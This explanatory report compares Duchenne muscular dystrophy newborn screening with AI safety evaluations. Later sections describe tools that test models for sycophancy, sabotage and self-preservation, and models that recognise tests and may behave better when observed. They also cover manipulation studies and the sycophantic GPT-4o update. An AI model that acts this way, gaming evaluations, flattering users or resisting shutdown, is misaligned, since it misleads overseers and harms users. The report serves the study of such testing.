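The DNA test looks for mutations in the dystrophin gene, and researchers have catalogued more than 7,000 of them. It also helps distinguish Duchenne from Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease that starts later and is caused by mutations in the same gene. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters. If a mutation removes whole groups, the cell can still read the rest and makes a shortened dystrophin that partly works, which usually causes Becker. If the mutation breaks up the grouping, the cell misreads everything after it and makes almost no dystrophin, which usually causes Duchenne. *From molecular correction to functional rescue* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes well-documented exceptions to this rule, so parents cannot always learn from the DNA result which disease their son has. Becker affects up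 to 8 boys in 100,000, and a programme looking for Duchenne will also find some of them.

States handle the second step differently. Minnesota planned to send samples with high CK-MM to an outside laboratory for DNA testing. Ohio left further testing to the baby's doctor, so parents there hear about a possible muscle disease before anyone has examined the gene.

### Treatments and their minimum ages

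No drug cures Duchenne. The main treatments approved in the United States, with the gene therapy's current limits, are these:

| Treatment | What it does | Youngest age |
|---|---|---|
| Prednisone, a steroid | Slows damage by reducing inflammation | Doctors do not agree on one |
| Deflazacort and vamorolone, also steroids | The same | 2 |
| Eteplirsen, golodirsen, viltolarsen and casimersen | Make cells skip part of the gene, in boys with suitable mutations | None stated |
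| Elevidys, a gene therapy | Uses a virus to carry a shortened dystrophin gene into muscle | 4, if the child can still walk |

A newborn could therefore start only an exon-skipping drug straight away, and only if he has a suitable mutation. An exon is a section of a gene. Skipping one can restore the three-letter grouping, so that the boy makes a shortened dystrophin like that of a Becker patient. He needs an infusion every week. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave all four drugs accelerated approval, which rests on a laboratory measure likely to predict benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that these drugs can restore small amounts of dystrophin yet make only a modest difference to strength.

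There are good biological reasons to start treatment early. Li and colleagues describe how muscle fibres die and are replaced by scar tissue and fat, while the cells that could regenerate them dwindle. The same dose of the same gene therapy therefore reaches much less working muscle in a boy of twelve than in a boy of four. But this doesn't establish that treating a baby is safe, or how much a boy loses by waiting until he is two or four.

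The safety record of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne, got worse while the federal decision on screening was pending. The FDA first approved it in 2023 for four- and five-year-olds who could walk, and later for a wider group. On 14 November 2025, after reports of fatal liver injury, the FDA restricted it to patients aged four and over who can still walk, and added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. It also required the manufacturer to follow 200 patients for at least a year after treatment to measure the risk to the liver. In December, the health secretary added Duchenne to the list.

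A second gene therapy may follow. Its developer, REGENXBIO (2026), hopes for accelerated approval in the second half of 2027. But a child who has had one virus-based therapy may be unable to have another, so the parents of a four-year-old may have to choose between the treatment available now and a possibly better one later.

### Brothers treated at different ages

Alex Kemper, a paediatrician at Nationwide Children's Hospital, led the federal evidence review. His group looked for evidence that boys identified by screening do better than boys diagnosed in the usual way. In May 2024 it reported that it had found very little and thought it was unlikely to find more. It published the finished review in *Pediatrics* in August 2025.

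Comparing brothers seemed the best way to learn whether earlier treatment helps. They usually share a mutation and a home, and once a family has one son with Duchenne, doctors test the next one early. Researchers need to measure both brothers at the same age, because a seven-year-old with Duchenne will walk better than his fourteen-year-old brother regardless of treatment timing. None of the sibling reports did this. In one pair, the older boy started steroids at eight and stopped walking at fourteen. The younger was diagnosed at five months and started steroids at five years, and at seven he could run but not jump. This doesn't show whether he was doing better than his brother had at seven. A London team studied 17 pairs and thought, from a graph, that the younger brothers scored higher after the age of eight, but its summary gave no figures. All these reports were conference abstracts without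 full papers.

Another pair of brothers, reported in March 2025, were both scored at age nine on a 34-point test of movement. The older scored 14 and the younger 32. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *PPMD Hosts Duchenne Early Intervention Symposium* (2025) describes the case, one of several that the charity gathered before the committee's vote. The comparison comes from a single family, and doctors are more likely to write up brothers whose outcomes differ. The younger boy also took part in two drug trials. He was diagnosed at four months but first treated at four years, so at best his case supports diagnosing boys before they are four.

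### The steroid study

The reviewers found one prospective study of very young boys. Anne Connolly and colleagues gave steroids twice a week to 23 boys with Duchenne, aged 18 months on average, and compared them with 12 untreated boys of similar age. They rated each boy's movement on a scale where 10 is the average for his age.

| | 23 treated boys | 12 untreated boys |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 4.2 | 6.6 |
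| Average score a year later | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Change | +0.6 | −1.3 |

The treated boys' average changed by 0.6 points from a year earlier, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.28). If their true average had not changed, chance alone would produce a shift at least that large 28% of the time. The difference between the two groups was significant, however (p = 0.03). They moved apart by 1.9 points, and if their true averages had changed by the same amount, chance would produce a gap at least that large only 3% of the time.

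Both can be true because untreated boys fall further behind their peers each year. A drug that merely holds a boy's score steady still helps him, but only a comparison with untreated boys can show this. The sizes of the two effects are consistent with this explanation. If the tests were ordinary t-tests, the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.5 points for the treated boys' gain and 0.8 for the gap between the groups. The gain is hardly larger than its standard error, while the gap is more than twice as large as its own.

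Still, the second result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers did not assign boys to treatment at random, and the untreated boys started 2.4 points higher. Children who score unusually low or high on one occasion tend to score nearer the average on the next, with or without treatment. The difference between the groups came mainly from eight treated boys who started with scores of three or less, where this effect would be largest. The untreated boys were still half a point ahead at the end of the year.

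Boys who were younger when they started the steroid did not gain more from it. The study suggests that steroids may help toddlers, but it did not test whether boys who start at age one do better than those who start at three, which is the comparison screening depends on.

### What the patient registries add

Larger sets of records suggest that starting steroids earlier lets boys walk for about a year longer. In a 2023 analysis of the Duchenne Registry, an American database of patients, boys who started at two or three needed a wheelchair full time at 12.9 years on average, compared with 12.0 for those who started between five and seven. The researchers did not test that difference statistically. At PPMD's symposium, Lauren Bogue reported that boys in the registry who started before five walked for about a year longer, and nearly two years longer among boys with mutations of similar expected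 severity. Holly Peay and colleagues combined records of 780 patients from four specialist clinics and found that those who started after five stopped walking 11 months sooner than those who started before four.

The similar results of the three analyses strengthen the evidence, although two of them used the same registry. An extra year of walking would matter a great deal to a boy and his family. But families who get steroids early may also see better doctors or manage the treatment more carefully, which could make early treatment look more effective than it is. Bias could also make it look less effective, because boys with severe symptoms tend to be diagnosed earlier and would lose the ability to walk sooner in any case. The analysis by mutation partly addresses this second bias.

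In the registry, boys diagnosed before their first birthday started steroids at 4.2 years on average, and boys diagnosed at four or five started at 5.2. So far, then, a diagnosis about four years earlier has brought treatment forward by only one year. Screening will bring it forward by more than that only if doctors start treating younger boys.

There is even less evidence on the newer drugs. One analysis compared 579 patients on eteplirsen with patients in older studies and estimated a median survival of 32.8 years with the drug and 27.4 years in the older studies. The patients on eteplirsen had started it at about age 12 on average, and the analysis did not account for their health at diagnosis or their other treatments. In a separate report on five boys who began an exon-skipping drug before the age of three, only two reached the usual milestones, such as walking by 15 months. The reviewers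 found no study of whether early detection improved access to gene therapy or its results.

### From nomination to the federal list

Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD) and the Muscular Dystrophy Association (MDA) nominated Duchenne for the US list in 2022. The federal advisory committee planned to decide at its meeting on 8 and 9 May 2025 (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2025), but the government dissolved the committee less than a month before. According to PPMD's *Duchenne Newborn Screening Action Center*, the charity and other advocates then worked with federal officials to get the review finished and published. Kemper, Duchenne specialists and some of the committee's former members discussed the review at a public workshop.

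Paul Melmeyer of the MDA told Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) that he had been very hopeful of a favourable vote. He may have been right, but the panel of specialists responsible for weighing the evidence never voted, and the decision passed to the agency and the health secretary.

In August, HRSA's *Notice with Request for Comment* (2025) gave the public 30 days to comment. The agency received 379 replies, 366 in favour and 11 against. It answered the main objections in *Addition of Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy to the Recommended Uniform Screening Panel* (2025). It said laboratories could add further steps using the same blood spot, in response to a complaint about false positives. It also addressed the objection that states lacked money for DNA testing, saying that the federal list does not require them to start immediately.

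Other opponents pointed out that no data show a benefit from treating newborns. HRSA accepted this, writing that treatment may improve outcomes, with "additional studies needed to establish the timing of treatment". It argued that an early diagnosis would let doctors monitor a boy and start treatment before he declined much. That is a sensible case for diagnosing him before two, the age at which he could begin an approved steroid. HHS made a stronger claim to the public in *Secretary Kennedy Adds Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy, Metachromatic Leukodystrophy to Newborn Screenings* (2025), announcing that early detection allows children to receive approved therapies "at the most effective time", although nobody yet knows when that is for Duchenne.

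Counting the comments cannot settle the matter, because two national charities had campaigned for the addition for years, and families who live with the disease have far more reason to write in than families whose babies might get a false positive. Their letters are good evidence of what a late diagnosis is like, but not of how well steroids work at age two.

### Supporters' reasons and the review's list of harms

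Supporters of screening point first to the long delay in diagnosis. Parents notice the first symptoms when their son is about two and a half, but the average age at diagnosis is between four and six, and Anderson says that years of advocacy have not lowered it. *Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, a review of treatments up to December 2025, explains that blood tests can mislead doctors because damaged muscle releases some of the same enzymes as a damaged liver. The available drugs slow the disease without reversing it, so a boy does not recover what he loses while waiting for a diagnosis. His parents may also have another affected son in that time.

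In a joint letter, MDA and PPMD added that therapists can adapt physiotherapy and exercise to the disease, and that screening finds boys regardless of their family's income or their doctor's experience. The World Duchenne Organization's white paper *The Time to Start NBS for Duchenne Is Now* gives parents' enthusiasm as its first reason to start screening. These benefits are real, and some do not depend on any drug. A single blood test in the second year could in principle provide many of them too, without the high readings that birth causes, but it would miss children who do not attend check-ups, whereas nearly every baby already has a heel prick.

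Kemper's group also listed the harms it had looked into. One was "patients in waiting", children who have a diagnosis but no symptoms and no treatment to start, as in New York's Krabbe programme. Another was what the reviewers called a "prognostic odyssey", in which parents avoid a long search for the diagnosis but then wait a long time to learn how severe the disease will be. This applies most to boys whose DNA does not clearly show whether they have Duchenne or Becker. Other harms came from treatment, such as side effects over more years, drugs that turn out not to work, and a gene therapy that rules out a later one.

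There is little research on how parents weigh these things. Bhattacharyya, Campoamor and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Benefits and Harms Associated with Early Diagnosis*, surveyed 45 parents who had at least two children with Duchenne. The parents rated their experience of early diagnosis at 0.39 on average, on a scale from −1 (harm) to +1 (benefit), and the rating did not clearly depend on how early the younger child was diagnosed. These parents already knew the disease from an older child. The news may affect parents differently if they have never heard of Duchenne and their baby looks well.

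Doctors also have little experience with babies who have Duchenne. A month after the federal decision, a clinician told NeurologyLive (2026) that "we have seen just some rare baby Duchenne cases", and expected groups of specialists to draw up standard plans for monitoring them. In September 2026, Li and colleagues still noted a tension between the decision to screen and the lack of data on treating newborns.

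### Costs and laboratory capacity

In *Impact of Newborn Screening for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, Smith, Hickingbotham and colleagues used a model to estimate that screening would cost $392,061 for each added year of life with a creatine kinase test and $447,170 with a genetic test. Pandor and colleagues, by contrast, had expected screening for MCAD deficiency to save money as well as lives. The Duchenne estimates depend on assumptions about how much early treatment helps, so a better drug could lower them a great deal and a disappointing trial could raise them. One of the researchers worked for PPMD, so the model is unlikely to have been designed to make screening look bad.

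Anderson instead cites an estimate that a late diagnosis costs a family $211,229 in medical bills and lost work, along with 20 lost working days a year and 17 trips to clinics in other states. She calls these costs avoidable. Some are, such as needless tests, but a boy diagnosed early still needs specialists, and his parents will still miss work to take him to appointments.

As part of the federal review, researchers surveyed 53 public screening programmes in early 2024, and 39 replied. Of the 36 that had not begun work on Duchenne, nearly half said they would need two to three years to start once they had permission. Many would have to buy more instruments. The main obstacles they named were finding staff to report results and keep track of babies, raising the screening fee, and DNA testing, but not the CK-MM assay.

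### States and countries that had acted by late 2026

Ohio planned to begin screening in April 2024, before the federal decision, and Minnesota followed in February 2025, according to MDA Quest's *MDA Advocacy Team Reports Updates in Newborn Screening Legislation* (2025). A Florida House committee voted 17 to 0 in March 2025 for a bill to require the test, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Florida House Bill H1089 Analysis* (2025). Massachusetts passed a law in August 2024 that set a deadline of June 2026.

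More states moved toward screening after December 2025. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Momentum Continues* (2026) reports that Tennessee's advisory committee approved adding Duchenne and that Nebraska's recommended the addition to the governor. Tennessee will start validating the test only when its new laboratory opens in 2027. Arizona expects to begin screening in 2027, as do several states whose laws require them to adopt a condition within two years of its joining the federal list. Most private health plans must cover the test without charging the family.

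Russia's health minister, Mikhail Murashko, announced in September 2026 that the country will add Duchenne to its national programme in 2027 (Гусенко, 2026, *С 2027 года в неонатальный скрининг добавят исследование на дистрофию Дюшенна*). He said that the test finds the disease early and that Circle of Kindness, a state-backed fund, lets treatment begin in time.

The uneven start of screening across US states could supply some of the evidence that the review lacked. For a few years, whether a boy is tested will depend on the state where he is born, much as it did for the Australian babies in the MCAD study. The Baby Duchenne network, led by researchers at the University of Rochester, plans to follow children in the states that screen. A fair comparison would also need to count boys with Duchenne in the states that do not, including those diagnosed late. It will take years, because most boys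 with Duchenne walk until they are at least nine, and the first babies tested in Ohio will not reach that age until 2033.

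## AI evaluations become cheap to make, and developers decide which ones count: 2023 to 2026

On 19 December 2025, three days after the American government added Duchenne to its screening list, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released Bloom, a program that writes new AI evaluations. The release included tests for four kinds of bad behaviour and results for 16 models. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that designing and generating all four tests took "a few days". Nobody had to nominate a behaviour or review the evidence for testing it.

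Researchers used to build such tests by hand, and they were small. SHADE-Arena, which measures whether an AI agent can secretly sabotage a task, has 17 environments. Bloom generates 100 scenarios at a time. But most test results do not oblige a developer to do anything. Since 2023, the large developers have published safety frameworks in which they choose the few results that require them to act.

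### From a description to a score

A researcher gives Bloom a written description of a behaviour, some settings and, if they like, a few example conversations. One of the first four behaviours was delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's psychotic or fantastical beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. AI models then do the rest of the work in four stages:

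1. A model studies the description and works out what to look for and how the behaviour might come about.
2. It writes scenarios meant to provoke the behaviour, such as a user who claims to talk to a pet by telepathy. Each scenario sets out the situation, the user's character and the instructions for the target, which is the model under test.
3. A model plays the user, along with any software tools the target tries to use, and adapts to the target's replies. In the sycophancy test it has five turns.
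4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

Gupta and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as positive:

elicitation rate = conversations scoring 7 or more ÷ all conversations

They ran 300 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. In a chart, Anthropic reported a delusional sycophancy rate of 0.00 for its own Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

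The scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so neither number, including Gemini's 88%, is the rate in ordinary use. Even if none of the 300 conversations scored 7 or more, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate in scenarios like these would extend up to 1%. Bloom has a cutoff score for a conversation but no cutoff rate for a model, so a developer has to decide what rate is too high.

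Anthropic's other program, Petri, came out in October 2025 and searches more widely. The researcher writes a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the target, and a judge scores the transcript for many behaviours at once, such as deceiving the user, helping with harmful requests or taking drastic steps nobody asked for. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try another approach. Petri is a multiplex test like MS/MS, because the judge can score the same transcripts for an additional behaviour.

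For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 scenarios with every target model, and three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic advised readers to use the scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

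Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would trust the results. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute uses it too.

### What became cheaper and what became dearer

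The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 now would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold for another.

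Testers save this money when a newer, cheaper model can do the same job, such as playing the user, but they don't save on the model being tested. A developer has to test its newest model at that model's own price, and on harder tasks than before, because a strong model gets full marks on the old ones.

Harder tasks tend to be longer, and their cost can rise faster than their length because the model has to process the whole conversation so far at every turn. If each turn adds one unit of text, a one-turn test requires processing 1 unit, and a 15-turn test, the length of Bloom's sabotage test, requires processing 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 units. Developers can lower the cost by storing and reusing some of this work, but a job that would take a person all day needs far more than 15 turns.

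Long tasks are also harder to grade. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or whether a model really finished a job, because the judge may be unable to tell. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But on the research tasks, measured against what Epoch expects of its employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The index, though cheaper, had missed a difference that would matter to anyone choosing between the two models.

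Cheaper models do not reduce the cost of testing people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of whether an AI model can manipulate people. The studies needed more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. If each participant cost $10, the total would be more than $100,000, excluding researchers' pay. Cheaper models also do not reduce the cost of recruiting people for laboratory studies of whether a model helps them do dangerous biology.

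The cost of a test has fallen most where a model can stand in for the person, the tools and the examiner, and the usefulness of such a test depends on how well the model does so.

### Agreement between judge models and people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the transcripts in exactly the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. These are six of the results:

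| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The best judge did well, particularly at the top and bottom of the scale, where accuracy matters most for a cutoff. With 40 transcripts the uncertainty is moderate, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.1 runs from about 0.74 to 0.93. The Claude judges had an advantage because the team had refined its instructions by correcting mistakes those models made. The spread in the table matters more than the top score, because a tester who switches to a cheaper judge could get nearly meaningless results from the same transcripts.

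A tester also cannot work out from a correlation how many positives are false. As with a blood test, the tester would need to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity and how common the behaviour is.

Claude Opus 4.1 ran and judged Bloom's tests, and it may have favored Claude models, which came out best overall. But it rated itself among the worst for self-preservation, meaning actions to resist being shut down or replaced, with a rate of 0.85. Petri's results are a further check, since its three judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Averaged across those judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about equally well and better than the other models.

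Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could find behaviour they knew was there. They gave ordinary Claude models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, such as flattering the user or growing more cheerful as a conversation went on. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong and consistent traits. A model that misbehaves rarely, or only when the stakes are real, would be a harder test.

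The results also depend on which model plays the user. With GPT-5 as the user, the gap between the increasingly cheerful model and the normal one shrank to about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 with other models. The ranking of models can also change with the evaluator's reasoning effort. The team ranked four Claude models at four effort levels for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour their own work when asked to judge neutrally. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Sonnet 4.5 was reliably the least biased, but the other three changed places. Anthropic's announcement describes the rankings as largely consistent, which is fair for the other settings the team varied but overstates the agreement across effort levels.

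These checks compare Bloom with human readers, with planted traits and with an earlier Anthropic test, whose ranking of four Claude models Bloom reproduced. None compares a score with what a model does among real users. The equivalent in newborn screening would be showing that a laboratory measures octanoylcarnitine correctly without knowing how many of the babies it flags will fall ill. Bloom simulates users and tools, so it cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences. To learn whether a score predicts anything, a developer would have to follow the tested models after release and see whether those with high scores cause more trouble.

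### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a baby's blood, which is the same whether or not anyone tests it, an AI model can detect that a conversation is a test, sometimes writes this in its reasoning, and may then behave better than it would in real use. In Bloom's first benchmarks, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4, did this repeatedly.

The three Claude models also had rates near zero for delusional sycophancy and sabotage. They may be better behaved, or recognising the test may have helped them score well. Recognition does not guarantee a good score, since Grok 4's rates were between 0.43 and 0.70 on all four behaviours.

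To make Petri's tests harder for models to recognise, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios with specific names, more background and less obvious temptations. It also added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and flags any that look implausible for rewriting. On Claude models, the new scenarios alone reduced how often the model said it was being tested by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. With a 47.3% reduction, a model that had mentioned being tested in 40 out of 100 conversations would mention it in about 21.

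If recognition had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, more of that behaviour should have appeared once recognition fell. The rates stayed about the same for most models, which is mildly reassuring. But around half of the recognition remained, and Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion. Several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after the change. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the temptation, which now came later and among more routine material, so a lower score on this measure did not mean a safer model.

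The other evidence is also slight. Gupta and colleagues removed conversations that were unrealistic or invalid, including those in which Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognise the test, and the measured rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. Developers now treat test recognition as an ongoing problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

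### OpenAI's five criteria

A developer could run thousands of such tests, so it has to decide which ones will affect a release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first did so in 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger protections. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and while it is still developing one that reaches the Critical threshold.

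OpenAI sets these thresholds only for what it calls Tracked Categories. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for that harm.
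- **Severe:** the harm, if it came about in this way, would meet that definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI will study five others, which it calls Research Categories, without setting thresholds: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, independent replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. This resembles Massachusetts's optional pilots for some newborn tests, except that OpenAI runs the pilot on its own products and decides when it ends.

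The second criterion can exclude a danger because it is hard to test, regardless of how large the danger is. OpenAI moved nuclear capabilities to the research list partly because nobody can study weapons development fully without access to classified information. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, so the decision is defensible.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to preparing only for harms that someone can name and measure. The 2023 version of the framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate concern, and the new version dropped them. Petri was designed to find behaviour that nobody had specified in advance, but under OpenAI's criteria such a discovery would have no threshold until the company revised its list.

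Within the Tracked Categories, OpenAI uses cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. Every covered model takes automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI says it needs these automated tests because it now releases models more often. Depending on the results, an internal Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If no score reaches its preset level, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and not order a deep dive.

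Screening programmes work this way, and they rely on the cheap test missing very little. But OpenAI also describes any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A low score is therefore a weaker reason to stop testing than the procedure implies, and deep dives are useful for checking some negative results as well as positive ones.

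### Persuasion and manipulation

The 2023 framework had covered persuasion, and its Critical level for that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category without moving it to the research list. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse after release.

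OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but it did not say which criterion persuasion failed. thezvi could find only one candidate, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and argued that persuasion can meet it. People persuaded by a model may no longer want to stop it, so a harm that looks reversible may not be reversed.

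Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored people at particular risk, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was troubled that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their systems approached it.

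An AI safety researcher who was not allowed to speak publicly thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to handle persuasion through its terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also be good for people. In one study, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

thezvi's argument is convincing for a model as powerful as the old Critical level described, but less so for an ordinary propaganda campaign, which other people can expose and answer. Nobody knows how close models will come to that level. Tests before release are one of the few ways to find out, so it would have made sense to keep persuasion at least as a Research Category.

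Five months later, in September 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company's new tests for manipulation would include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

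In the trials that King describes, researchers measured people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group had no AI, another talked to a model with a persuasive goal, and the third talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and asked participants to make a choice, such as how to invest simulated money or which dietary supplement they preferred. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and found that it used them most when explicitly instructed to manipulate.

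These trials weaken the argument that persuasion cannot be tested before release, but they also support part of it. A model's success in one area did not predict its success in another, and it did worst on health, so a single score would not be enough. King also notes that behaviour in a controlled study may not carry over to ordinary life.

The two companies disagree less about the danger than their lists suggest. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, still calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. It recommends against costly security measures for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point about society's defenses, but concluded that it did not need a threshold.

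Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's documents for legal reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, lists it as one of four systemic risks. The framework has numbered tiers describing what a more dangerous model could do for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI still prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand. Monitoring has the advantage of observing real users, but it detects harm only after people have begun to be affected.

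### OpenAI's criteria beside Wilson and Jungner's

OpenAI's criteria do the same job as Wilson and Jungner's principles, which is to keep a list short when testing is easy. The match between them is only partial:

| OpenAI's criterion | Nearest of Wilson and Jungner's principles |
|---|---|
| Plausible | 7. Doctors understand the disease's natural history |
| Measurable | 5. A suitable test exists |
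| Severe | 1. The disease is a serious problem |
| Net new | None |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | None |

The first pair matches only loosely. Doctors learn a disease's natural history by watching patients, whereas OpenAI requires only a plausible way for a harm to occur, even if it never has. OpenAI could hardly require more, because it aims to prevent the first case.

OpenAI's five criteria have no counterpart to the principles about responding to a positive result. None requires a safeguard already shown to work. The fifth even favours harms that cannot be repaired, though such harms can still be preventable.

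OpenAI has a reasonable defence. A positive result is useful even without a proven safeguard, because a developer can keep the model unreleased, an option with no equivalent for a doctor who finds an untreatable disease in a newborn. OpenAI also deals with safeguards later, once a model reaches a threshold. Staff must then write a report that matches each route to harm with a safeguard, and choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach. OpenAI describes its Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

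An ongoing safeguard may still be ineffective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but criticizes it for not stating how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards are adequate. The Safety Advisory Group judges this case by case, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group.

Google DeepMind leaves the response even more open. Its framework lets the company wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific protections, because it cannot always predict what will suit future models. The April 2026 version also added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomed these because they prompt action earlier, but thought the company could justify its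 choice of thresholds better and noted that it still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Neither company's framework has an equivalent of American newborn screening's separate evidence group for decisions to add or remove a category.

OpenAI is revising its list again. In August 2026 it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were by then reaching or approaching the highest thresholds. The 2025 framework names no safeguards for Critical capabilities and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had met the Critical threshold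 for cybersecurity for the first time.

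## When an AI test comes back positive: responses in 2025 and 2026

Astra reached a threshold for which OpenAI had never specified safeguards. Sixteen months earlier, by contrast, the company knew how to fix a misbehaving model, but none of its tests had detected the problem.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and rash decisions. OpenAI explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had only those testers' impressions to weigh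 against the good results, and it released the update.

OpenAI had a remedy ready because it still had the previous version. It began restoring that version on 28 April and finished in about a day. The company had no written plan specifically for sycophancy and did not need one. People had been using the old version for weeks, so OpenAI knew how it behaved.

Rolling back the update removed only the sycophancy that the update had added. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a later test with prompts designed to draw out flattery, in which GPT-4o gave sycophantic replies 14.5% of the time and its successor, GPT-5, about 5%. In real conversations, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These last two figures are early and come from a company measuring its own product, but they describe ordinary use, and developers have seldom published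 such evidence for a fix.

### Claude Opus 4 and the commitment to pause

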